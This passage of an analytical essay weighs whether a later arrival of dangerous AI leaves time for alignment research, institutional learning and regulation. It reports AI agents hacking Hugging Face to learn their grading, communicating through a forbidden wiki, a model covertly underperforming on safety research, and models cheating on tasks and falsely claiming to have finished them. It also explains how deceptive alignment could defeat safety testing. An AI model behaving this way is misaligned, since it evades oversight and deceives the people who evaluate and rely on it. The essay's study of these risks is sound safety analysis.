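Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that they are most open to being wrong about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", with self-improvement as his example. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. He argues that an AI system could build its own successor without being humanlike, economically transformative or superintelligent, since none of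 these implies any of the others. Medical treatments need clinical trials that can last 10 to 15 years, and a laboratory can't shorten them by improving its software. Narayanan also reported that the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply over roughly two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Others think self-improvement is close and would change nearly everything. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. By 2030 he expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. He changed his mind over about three months, partly after watching AI's progress on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended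 ones is growing. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If Patel is right that skill at checkable tasks will be enough to automate AI research, their result may not hold for long.

Even forecasters who expect slower progress no longer rule out very fast progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, but also gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts that chance above 50%. Someone with Erdil's timeline could reasonably expect to have years to learn control, but couldn't rely on having them.

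### Small failures before large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to fail visibly in minor jobs because organizations test new technology there first. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot takes the request too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down, and its makers would have to redesign it. Such a robot would never get to run a factory, let alone take over the world to make more paperclips.

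Real failures have sometimes followed this pattern. The company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already found. People discovered the problem by using the tool, and the failure didn't threaten humanity. But patients may have suffered before anyone noticed, so the example supports the argument only if the early failures of more powerful systems are also small enough to survive.

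Narayanan and Kapoor give several examples of people responding to such failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. The safest self-driving car companies have tended to do best. Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its license. They think Uber and Cruise failed partly because they were unsafe.

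They also discuss social media algorithms, a case in which people responded badly. Critics have blamed these algorithms for many harms, but it is hard to prove that a particular algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators have been slow to act. By contrast, when a self-driving car hits somebody, everyone knows which company to blame. An AI failure is therefore a useful warning only if people can tell what caused it, and they won't always be able to.

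The strongest recent evidence comes from a series of incidents in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Some other OpenAI agents communicated with each other through an old wiki, which they weren't allowed to do, and others attacked a software repository.

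Kapoor and Narayanan think these incidents support the claim that weaker systems fail first. The agents were still far from causing serious harm, they hid their traces badly, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair point, since most people worried about AI in 2025 would have been relieved to hear that the first widely publicized rogue agents would be cheating on an exam.

The incidents are worse for the premise that people will act on failures. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI hadn't taken adequate precautions. They now admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. The second admission is important because the robot in their paperclip example shows its faults in a minor job before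 anyone trusts it with a major one, but OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company before they had passed evaluation.

### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

Even if people see the failures and respond, what they learn still has to work on stronger systems. This can work well, as it did in aviation. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Britain put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, imitating thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. They had found that repeated pressurization weakened the fuselage, and manufacturers used this knowledge to design later jets, including much bigger ones.

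The lesson carried over because metal fatigue works in much the same way in a large aircraft as in a small one. The test was also informative because a fuselage behaves the same in a tank as in the air. It can't recognize that it is being tested, and it has no motive to hide a weakness until the test is over.

A sufficiently capable AI system might appear to have good goals while people are testing it, then behave harmfully once it has enough power. This possibility is called *deceptive alignment*. To see how it would undermine testing, suppose that 10% of systems are dangerous, that safe systems always pass a safety test, and that dangerous ones fail half the time. If a system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.01%. But if dangerous systems can recognize the tests and behave well during them, they always pass too, and the chance remains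 10% no matter how many tests of this kind a system passes.

Correcting the failures that people do find could even be misleading. If developers retrain every system they catch deceiving them, they might end up with honest systems or with systems that deceive them in ways they can't detect, and both results would look like progress. Aircraft designers don't have this problem, because repairing the cracks they find doesn't make the remaining cracks harder to detect.

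Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay calls deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers already test for it and can use AI to help detect it. Developers can also examine the inside of an AI system, which a bank can't do with an employee it suspects of fraud. And people can put several defenses outside the system to limit the damage it can do if it fools its testers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the advantage of looking inside depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in methods for understanding it. Their answer therefore depends on detection keeping up with deception, and studying aircraft can't establish that it will.

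The incidents of 2026 don't settle this either. Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged that the rogue agents were so bad at covering their tracks. Many people in AI safety expect later agents to learn to reason covertly, which they think will make alignment harder. Both could be right, since one claim is about current agents and the other about future ones. Also, people only hear about the agents that somebody catches. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, links to a report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. The fact that somebody noticed should reassure the optimists a little, but anyone who hopes to use AI to make AI safer would want to know how often such behavior goes undetected.

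Some lessons probably carry over to stronger systems better than others. If developers learn from years of good behavior to trust a certain kind of system, that lesson could fail with a stronger system that is better at pretending. Giving every system only the access it needs for its task is useful whether or not the system is honest. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many measures that likewise don't require knowing a system's real goals, including monitoring, automatic shutdown when a system crosses a safety limit, and the use of simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones.

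Even these measures could fail against stronger systems, since a barrier that stops a mediocre hacker may not stop a brilliant one. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable ones only if they invest enough in new methods. The premise that lessons carry over is therefore plausible for ways of limiting what a system can do, as long as people keep improving them, but much weaker for evidence that a system has good intentions.

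### Preparing for failures in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor put a lot of weight on *resilience*, the capacity of a society to deal with harm, because they don't assume that people will learn every lesson in time. A resilient society prepares so that failures are less likely to cause harm and do less damage when they happen. For AI, this includes early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of incidents, and better defenses where an attacker would strike. To reduce fraudulent email, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor would improve the filters that catch it before trying to build an AI model that refuses to write it, since the model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for fraud from one meant for marketing.

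Resilience supports the argument about learning because people can learn from a disaster only if enough of them survive it with working institutions. If better defenses reduce the damage from an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, a potential catastrophe becomes a warning event.

But these defenses take years to build, and Kapoor and colleagues describe resilience as the most neglected part of the response to AI. They say slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, although they oppose preserving existing institutions for their own sake. Their optimism therefore depends partly on work people haven't yet done, much as Kokotajlo's lower estimate under Plan A depends on governments using a delay well.

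Some ways of building resilience could also make things worse if dangerous AI comes early. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition among AI companies and the release of models that anyone can download, because they fear concentrated power and want defenders to have good tools. They admit that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. The argument assumes that nothing else gets worse in the meantime, but the preparation itself might make control harder.

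Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their case for slow economic change is largely separate from their case for safety, and that a person can accept one without the other. Their case for safety is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If invention alone sped up, they could keep most of their optimism, since a more capable system with little access and good monitoring might still do little harm.

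Faster diffusion would be more serious. The original essay concedes that regulation might be harder if people adopted AI so rapidly that regulators couldn't intervene until it was too late, though it reported no such adoption in high-stakes work. If banks, hospitals and armies all handed important decisions to AI within two years, they wouldn't have a long series of minor jobs in which to discover its faults. Kapoor and Narayanan say they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investments and policies. Carla was assuming that control would have forty years to develop and wouldn't need to advance quickly.

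## Whether more years produce better alignment research

Forty years would also give people time to study alignment directly, without waiting for AI systems to fail. If dangerous AI arrived in 2032 instead of 2070, they would have 38 fewer years, but most of the research might still get done. A frightened government could hire ten times as many researchers, and AI systems could do some of the work. How much Carla's confidence should fall depends on whether more researchers, money and AI systems can make up for the lost years.

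### Steps that extra staff cannot shorten

*Parallel* research is work that people can divide up and do at the same time, such as testing a thousand AI systems for the same fault. In *serial* research, each step needs the result of the one before. If alignment takes ten serial steps of nine months each, it will take seven and a half years no matter how many people work on it.

Most projects combine the two. Suppose this one also needs 1,000 person-years of parallel work, which other researchers can do alongside the ten steps. Fifty researchers would finish that work in 20 years, and a hundred would finish it in ten. About 133 would finish it in seven and a half years, the same time the ten steps take, so hiring more people wouldn't finish the project any sooner.

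Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this difference would favor dangerous AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he argued that friendly AI (FAI), his term for AI with goals that are good for humanity, would need more mathematics and insight than unfriendly AI, which developers could cobble together from many separate pieces and a lot of computing power. Economic growth supplies more people and computers, so he expected it to help the unfriendly project more. He therefore preferred slower growth, and a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 rather than 2035. For example, if friendly AI needed thirty years of work that had to be done in sequence, starting in 2013, it would be ready in 2043, eight years after the earlier date and twelve years before the later one.

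Commenters objected that a weaker economy might slow alignment research just as much, which would only postpone the same outcome. They added that scientists have ways of making serial work more parallel, such as peer review, and that mathematicians have explored some new areas quickly as a result. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that growth should make work less parallel, which would help the projects that most need serial effort. These are good objections to wanting a recession, but they don't remove the problem for Carla. If alignment has long serial steps, AI's early arrival leaves some of them unfinished, whatever the economy is doing.

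In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares describes a toy model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

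Soares made these numbers up, but he says even 25 years feels fast. He is thinking of work like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where somebody has to go away for years and rethink the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, and that finding better ones takes a new generation, trained in the old ideas but young enough to drop them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many brilliant people join in. Studying how existing systems behave is much easier to do in parallel, and he can imagine a large number of researchers examining the first artificial mind.

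One commenter noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial kinds of work, whereas engineers working in parallel can move very fast, as they have in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers can help once somebody invents the framework. Another commenter doubted that people need a complete theory. Practical methods might be enough to align the next AI system, provided that system then helps people align the one after it.

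There isn't much evidence about how long the serial part is. The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure about serial depth than about anything else in his essay on timing, and says that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most. Paul Christiano, one of the optimists AI Impacts interviewed, appears to reject the idea that safety research is less parallel than other AI research, according to an answer to the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?* If the serial part takes two years, Carla could move her date to 2032 and still have time for it, but if it takes 25, she would have to hope that researchers don't need it.

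### Reasons to start later

Even if alignment takes a lot of work, people might do it better shortly before advanced AI arrives. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, the economist asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They would have known far too little to be useful. Hanson said it makes sense to build up a field only just before you need it, and that saving resources leaves you with more of them later. For example, money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 23 years.

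Hanson (2022) repeats the argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* and says that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how those systems worked. He makes an exception for AI that arrives suddenly and unpredictably, because people could only prepare for it beforehand. If the average wait for such an arrival were 200 years, the chance would be 0.5% each year, which he considers high enough that people had "better do something". But he thinks a sudden arrival is unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements.

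In 2019 Hanson also thought AI was at least a century away, and his conclusion depends heavily on that. His rule is to build a field when the time left is about as long as the field takes to build. Lifland and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and anyone who believes them and applies Hanson's rule would work on alignment immediately. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people in 1500 couldn't have planned how to control the organizations of the 20th century, but denies that we are in their position.

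Ord (2014) explains in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that waiting makes some kinds of work less valuable and others more valuable. He compares people facing a distant threat to someone nearsighted who can't make out its shape. A researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

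Recruiting people is different, since new recruits can recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent on building a movement could easily produce a hundred hours of work later. Training people early is also valuable, as is noticing early that everyone is heading in the wrong direction. So he recommended about a decade of recruiting, training and choosing a direction, with more of the specific research to follow. (A survey he cited gave 2040 as the median date for roughly human-level AI.)

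The field's history fits this fairly well. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundations and strategy made up 67% of the field's notable events in 2005–2013 and only 6% in 2024–2026. Most safety researchers now do experiments on language models, which hardly anyone was thinking about in 2013. The early work may still have helped by attracting the people who now run the experiments. Some early technical work is also still used. By 2017 researchers were training models to predict which behavior people would prefer from an AI system, and companies later made this a standard part of training language models.

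Some people go further than Ord and think that most useful work has to wait for AI systems very close to the dangerous ones. A commenter on Soares's note gave an example from image recognition that lends this view some support. Researchers can make little sense of what a small network trained on handwritten digits has learned, but they understand much of what a larger network trained on photographs has learned, so better systems made the research easier. Soares imagines a researcher at an AI company telling him that once such systems exist, the best minds will join in and do many researcher-years of work, even if few calendar years remain. He replies that this assumes alignment needs little serial work.

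Neither helps Carla much. If Soares is right, she needs her forty years, but people have to spend them on hard theory that they may have no urgent reason to do. If useful work needs near-final systems, most of the years before 2060 will add little except money and trained people. The time between near-final systems and dangerous ones is then what matters, as with warning events, and a late arrival date doesn't guarantee that it will be long.

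### People and money

Alignment was a tiny field for a long time, so even a few years now add a lot to the total research. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to his figures since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year for technical staff.

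At that rate, the technical field doubles about every 3.6 years, so half of all its work comes from the latest 3.6 years. Losing a few years at the end would therefore remove much more parallel research than losing the same number at the beginning. But Carla can't extend the curve very far. It would give three million technical safety researchers by 2070, and Ord had warned that this kind of growth levels off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest.

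McAleese's count is also rough. He worked mostly from staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and he says he could be missing people at the large AI companies, where many employees work on safety only some of the time. A commenter who noticed that he kept revising his past figures upward suggested the true number might be 50–100% higher. Another pointed out that AI companies seemed to be growing by 30–40% a year, so the alignment field may be growing while its share of AI research shrinks.

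Headcount may not be a good measure of progress. If the number of technical staff rose steadily from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025, they did about 1,300 person-years of work, more than all the parallelizable work in Soares's toy model. But in a version he called more realistic, only 10% of people do the job correctly, and only half the time. Under those assumptions, about 65 of the 1,300 person-years were spent doing the job correctly.

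Funding is growing faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts 2025 funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder, at $409 million. Coefficient plans to spend $1 billion in 2026 on AI and other catastrophic risks. It says that $351 million of its 2025 commitments went to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams and count some money twice because funders give to each other.

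It takes time to turn money into research. Resolution, a new alignment organization, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the rest depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff in two years. Even 80 would add only about an eighth to McAleese's technical total.

Some funders pay for research that AI companies might neglect. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announces about £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million with many backers. OpenAI reasons that current methods might not scale as people expect, which would make foundational work by outsiders especially important. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler similarly worries that too many researchers fix faults in today's models without showing that the fixes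 will work on much more powerful ones.

The next increase in AI safety funding depends partly on two companies listing their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Investors will presumably pay most for those shares if AI is advancing quickly, so the money may be most plentiful when the fewest years are left to spend it. That would suit parallel research but do little for Soares's 25-year pieces.

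### AI labor in place of years

The most optimistic view of short timelines is that AI will do the research itself. Alexander (2023), in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, wrote that there will probably be many generations of AI between the chatbots of 2023 and a system that could kill everyone. Some of them might be as clever as Einstein and still willing to work for us. Millions of these systems might solve alignment in "centuries of subjective time" before the dangerous one arrived. Alexander imagined genius-level AI in the 2030s and the dangerous kind in the 2040s, which would leave only about a decade of calendar time. He still put the risk of human extinction at about 33%.

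If Alexander is right, calendar years are a poor measure of preparation. Suppose dangerous AI is six years away at the current pace, and then AI doubles the speed of both capabilities research and alignment research. Dangerous AI would arrive in three years, but researchers would still complete six years' worth of alignment research by then. In general, the amount of alignment research is the original number of years multiplied by the alignment speed-up and divided by the capabilities speed-up.

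| Speed of capabilities research | Speed of alignment research | Calendar years left | Years' worth of alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 | 6 |
| 2× | Normal | 3 | 3 |
| 2× | 1.5× | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2× | 2× | 3 | 6 |
| 5× | 5× | 1.2 | 6 |

Legislatures, courts and regulators get only the calendar years. In the last row, alignment researchers lose nothing and governments lose almost five years.

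A doubling is plausible, since the evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic already makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress is much harder than making employees more productive by the same factor. Employees who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

A thousand extra AI researchers can't shorten a serial research project of ten nine-month steps if each step has to wait for the one before. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person might finish the thinking for each step in a few days. But if three months of every step consist of experiments that can't be sped up, the project will still take a little over two and a half years, which is only about three times faster than before.

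### Whether alignment can keep pace

For alignment research to speed up as much as capabilities research, the AI systems doing it need feedback on whether they have succeeded. They had this feedback in the best test so far, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) picked ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a way of training the fault out of a small model, tried it for about half an hour, checked the score and started again, for up to 48 hours.

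The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also did well on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher.

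Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was not quite fair. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The humans' main contribution may have been the tests. When the agents worked on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so somebody had to choose several good ones. The experiment shows that AI can greatly speed up work on faults that people already know how to measure, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole.

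Much of the rest is hard to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, note that capabilities researchers can usually train a model and test whether it has improved. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would turn on people if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance, so they have to judge how much indirect evidence means. Physicists' mistaken belief in the aether, the substance that supposedly carried light, did no great harm before they corrected it, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody found the error.

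Bowkis and colleagues think AI could make such errors harder to find, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training AI on human approval will tend to leave the mistakes people don't notice. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might save a test for deception under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. Copies of an AI system may also all make the same mistakes, because they have the same training. If five studies each have a 20% chance of a serious error, the chance that all five have one is about 0.03% when the errors are independent, but could be as high as 20% when the studies share a flaw.

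People also have to trust the systems that do the work. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using forbidden data, and threw those runs out. Other systems do worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. People can catch this kind of cheating fairly easily. Alexander was more afraid that deceptively aligned systems, which he calls "sleeper agents", would hand over an alignment solution that was convincing but wrong. He thought this would be less dangerous if people could check the solution themselves, though he admitted that generations of students have used Newton's theory of gravity without noticing that it was slightly wrong.

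The remaining requirement is computing power. Most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues used models small enough to train on a single chip, although the agents also succeeded with two much larger models when given a week. Experiments on a company's best systems would need far more chips, which the company could instead use to make its next system more capable. If alignment teams don't get more computing power as their AI assistants get faster, the assistants will spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

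These limits make AI unlikely to speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research unless people deliberately favor alignment. Suppose alignment researchers now spend half their time on tasks that a test can check and half on judgments that AI can't yet make reliably. If AI does the first half ten times faster, alignment research goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if the first half took no time, the research would go only twice as fast. If a company's capabilities research went five times faster, its alignment research would fall far behind. Lifland and colleagues say that AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

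Resolution is trying to make more of the work checkable. Its founders think theory would help people decide which automated research to believe, since "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, also worked on the warning by Bowkis and colleagues. Yudkowsky and Soares consider theory the most serial kind of work. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. That leaves time for at most four nine-month steps, unless AI can shorten them.

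## Whether laws and institutions use the time they have

AI may speed up research, but it can't do much to shorten a parliamentary session. People will still need calendar time to notice a danger, agree on a rule, write it and enforce it. Carla expects governments and companies to do all this before 2070. Forty years is more than enough time to pass a law if they start early enough, but scholars of technology have long doubted that they will.

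### Too early to know, too late to change

Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that nobody can predict a new technology's effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that it is hard to change. In Los Angeles, for example, scientists traced smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, when much of the city already relied on driving.

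If this *Collingridge dilemma* is real, the useful time for making a law is between when people understand a technology's harms and when the technology is no longer easy to change. Suppose these moments come six and ten years after the technology is introduced. A law that takes three years would then be finished with a year to spare. If the technology develops and spreads twice as fast, these moments come after three and five years, and the same law is a year late. Legislators would have to work one and a half times as fast to finish it in time.

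Shen (2026) thinks AI makes the dilemma worse, because it changes quickly, is hard to see inside, spreads across many industries and can set off chains of failures. But history contradicts the most pessimistic version of the dilemma. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that industrial countries have controlled many technological dangers since the 1970s, and he tries to explain why they managed some better than others.

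Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A factory process may be new, but regulators already understand the chemicals in its smoke. Nuclear reactors and airliners can fail in ways nobody fully predicts, but a fairly small number of competent organizations run them, engineers can add several layers of protection, and almost everyone agrees on strict control. When the danger comes from research, authorities can delay the research. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, while experts assessed the risk. They then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson admits it is hard to tell whether this was good management or luck.

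People have had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, with dangers that depend on how society reacts to an invention, and with technologies too vaguely defined to regulate as one thing. Parson includes AI in this last group. The most advanced AI does resemble nuclear power in that only a few companies can train it, and regulators can watch a few companies much more easily than millions of users. But the ways it might cause a catastrophe are new and disputed, and most of the research is private, so governments can't stop that research by withdrawing grants.

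Many of the successes Parson cites also came late. People put "millions of dirty cars on the road first", he says, and only then started cleaning them up. He counts this as success only where nature doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Anyone who expects regulation to catch up with AI has to assume, similarly, that AI won't do sudden or irreversible harm first. For dangers that might do such harm, Parson advises imposing controls before the risks are well understood and letting technically competent officials tighten or loosen them later.

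### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for doubt in 2017, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He described a 1968 experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people stay because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by showing everyone that it is acceptable to leave.

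He argued that AI would never set off such an alarm. Experts can always explain an impressive result by saying that the task was easier than it looked, and sometimes they are right, as they were about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even the people closest to an invention can badly misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky therefore expected people to keep disagreeing about AGI until shortly before it arrived.

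Grace (2021) replied that people don't usually escape danger this way, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, but the person sitting with actors still stayed in the room. Grace thinks people more often respond to a danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few brave people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process isn't obviously good enough for AI.

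An alarm could make everyone act at once, even if it came late. But if concern has to build gradually, faster AI progress leaves less time for that.

Events since then support parts of both. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes an alarm, such as an achievement that everyone agrees means AGI is near, from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. It gives a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, but experts still disagreed about how close AGI was, much as Yudkowsky predicted. Governments and companies acted in 2026 without a universally accepted alarm, mainly in response to security failures, although they argued a lot about what the failures meant.

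### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations and adopted the law in June 2024. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loans, were due to apply on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

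They didn't apply on that date either. On November 19, 2025, the Commission announced a plan to delay them (Euronews, 2025). The delay became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into certain products that EU safety law already covers. The EU says the necessary standards and support measures have to be in place first (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*).

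This delay matters less for catastrophic risk, because the postponed rules mostly concern everyday uses of AI. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so legislators can add a rule within months when the harm is obvious. Still, when the AI Act passed in 2024, it included protections that companies wouldn't have to provide for years.

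American states have moved faster. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act requires similar frameworks and obliges developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

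The table shows how long after adoption each law's main duties start to apply. To show how much AI might change in the meantime, the last column uses METR's 2025 estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

| Duty | Signed or adopted | Applies from | Wait | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: published safety frameworks | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.4× |
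| New York: frameworks and incident reports | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 3× |
| Illinois: independent audits | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months | Over 5× |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | June 2024 | December 2027 | 42 months | 60× |
| EU: high-risk systems in products | June 2024 | August 2028 | 50 months | 140× |

A sixtyfold increase in task length doesn't make AI sixty times as dangerous, and progress may not continue at the same rate. But the legislators who wrote the high-risk rules in 2024 had to guess what AI would be like in 2027, while California's legislators could mostly describe systems that already existed.

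The laws that apply soonest are the ones that need the least preparation. A company can publish its own safety plan almost immediately, but an independent audit requires auditors who know what to look for, and a product rule requires technical standards that many countries and companies can accept. The earliest laws therefore leave most of the judgment about safety to the company. Faster AI progress could make that judgment harder to trust, but it wouldn't do much to speed up the training of auditors.

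Even a law passed quickly can go out of date. According to TensorFeed, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would need a ninth as many in 2027, well below the threshold.

California's SB 53 has had some effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with the law and the EU's code for general-purpose models. Two months later, its agents hacked Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan found that, despite the law and its own framework, OpenAI hadn't taken precautions that people already knew how to take.

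### A shutdown in three days

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could move much faster than any of these laws. In late May, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order to set up voluntary reviews of new models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the signing after a few last-minute phone calls. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks passed on the industry's objections, and that Trump said the order "gets in the way" of America's lead over China.

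Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government would get up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft. The published order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that its section on model reviews does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

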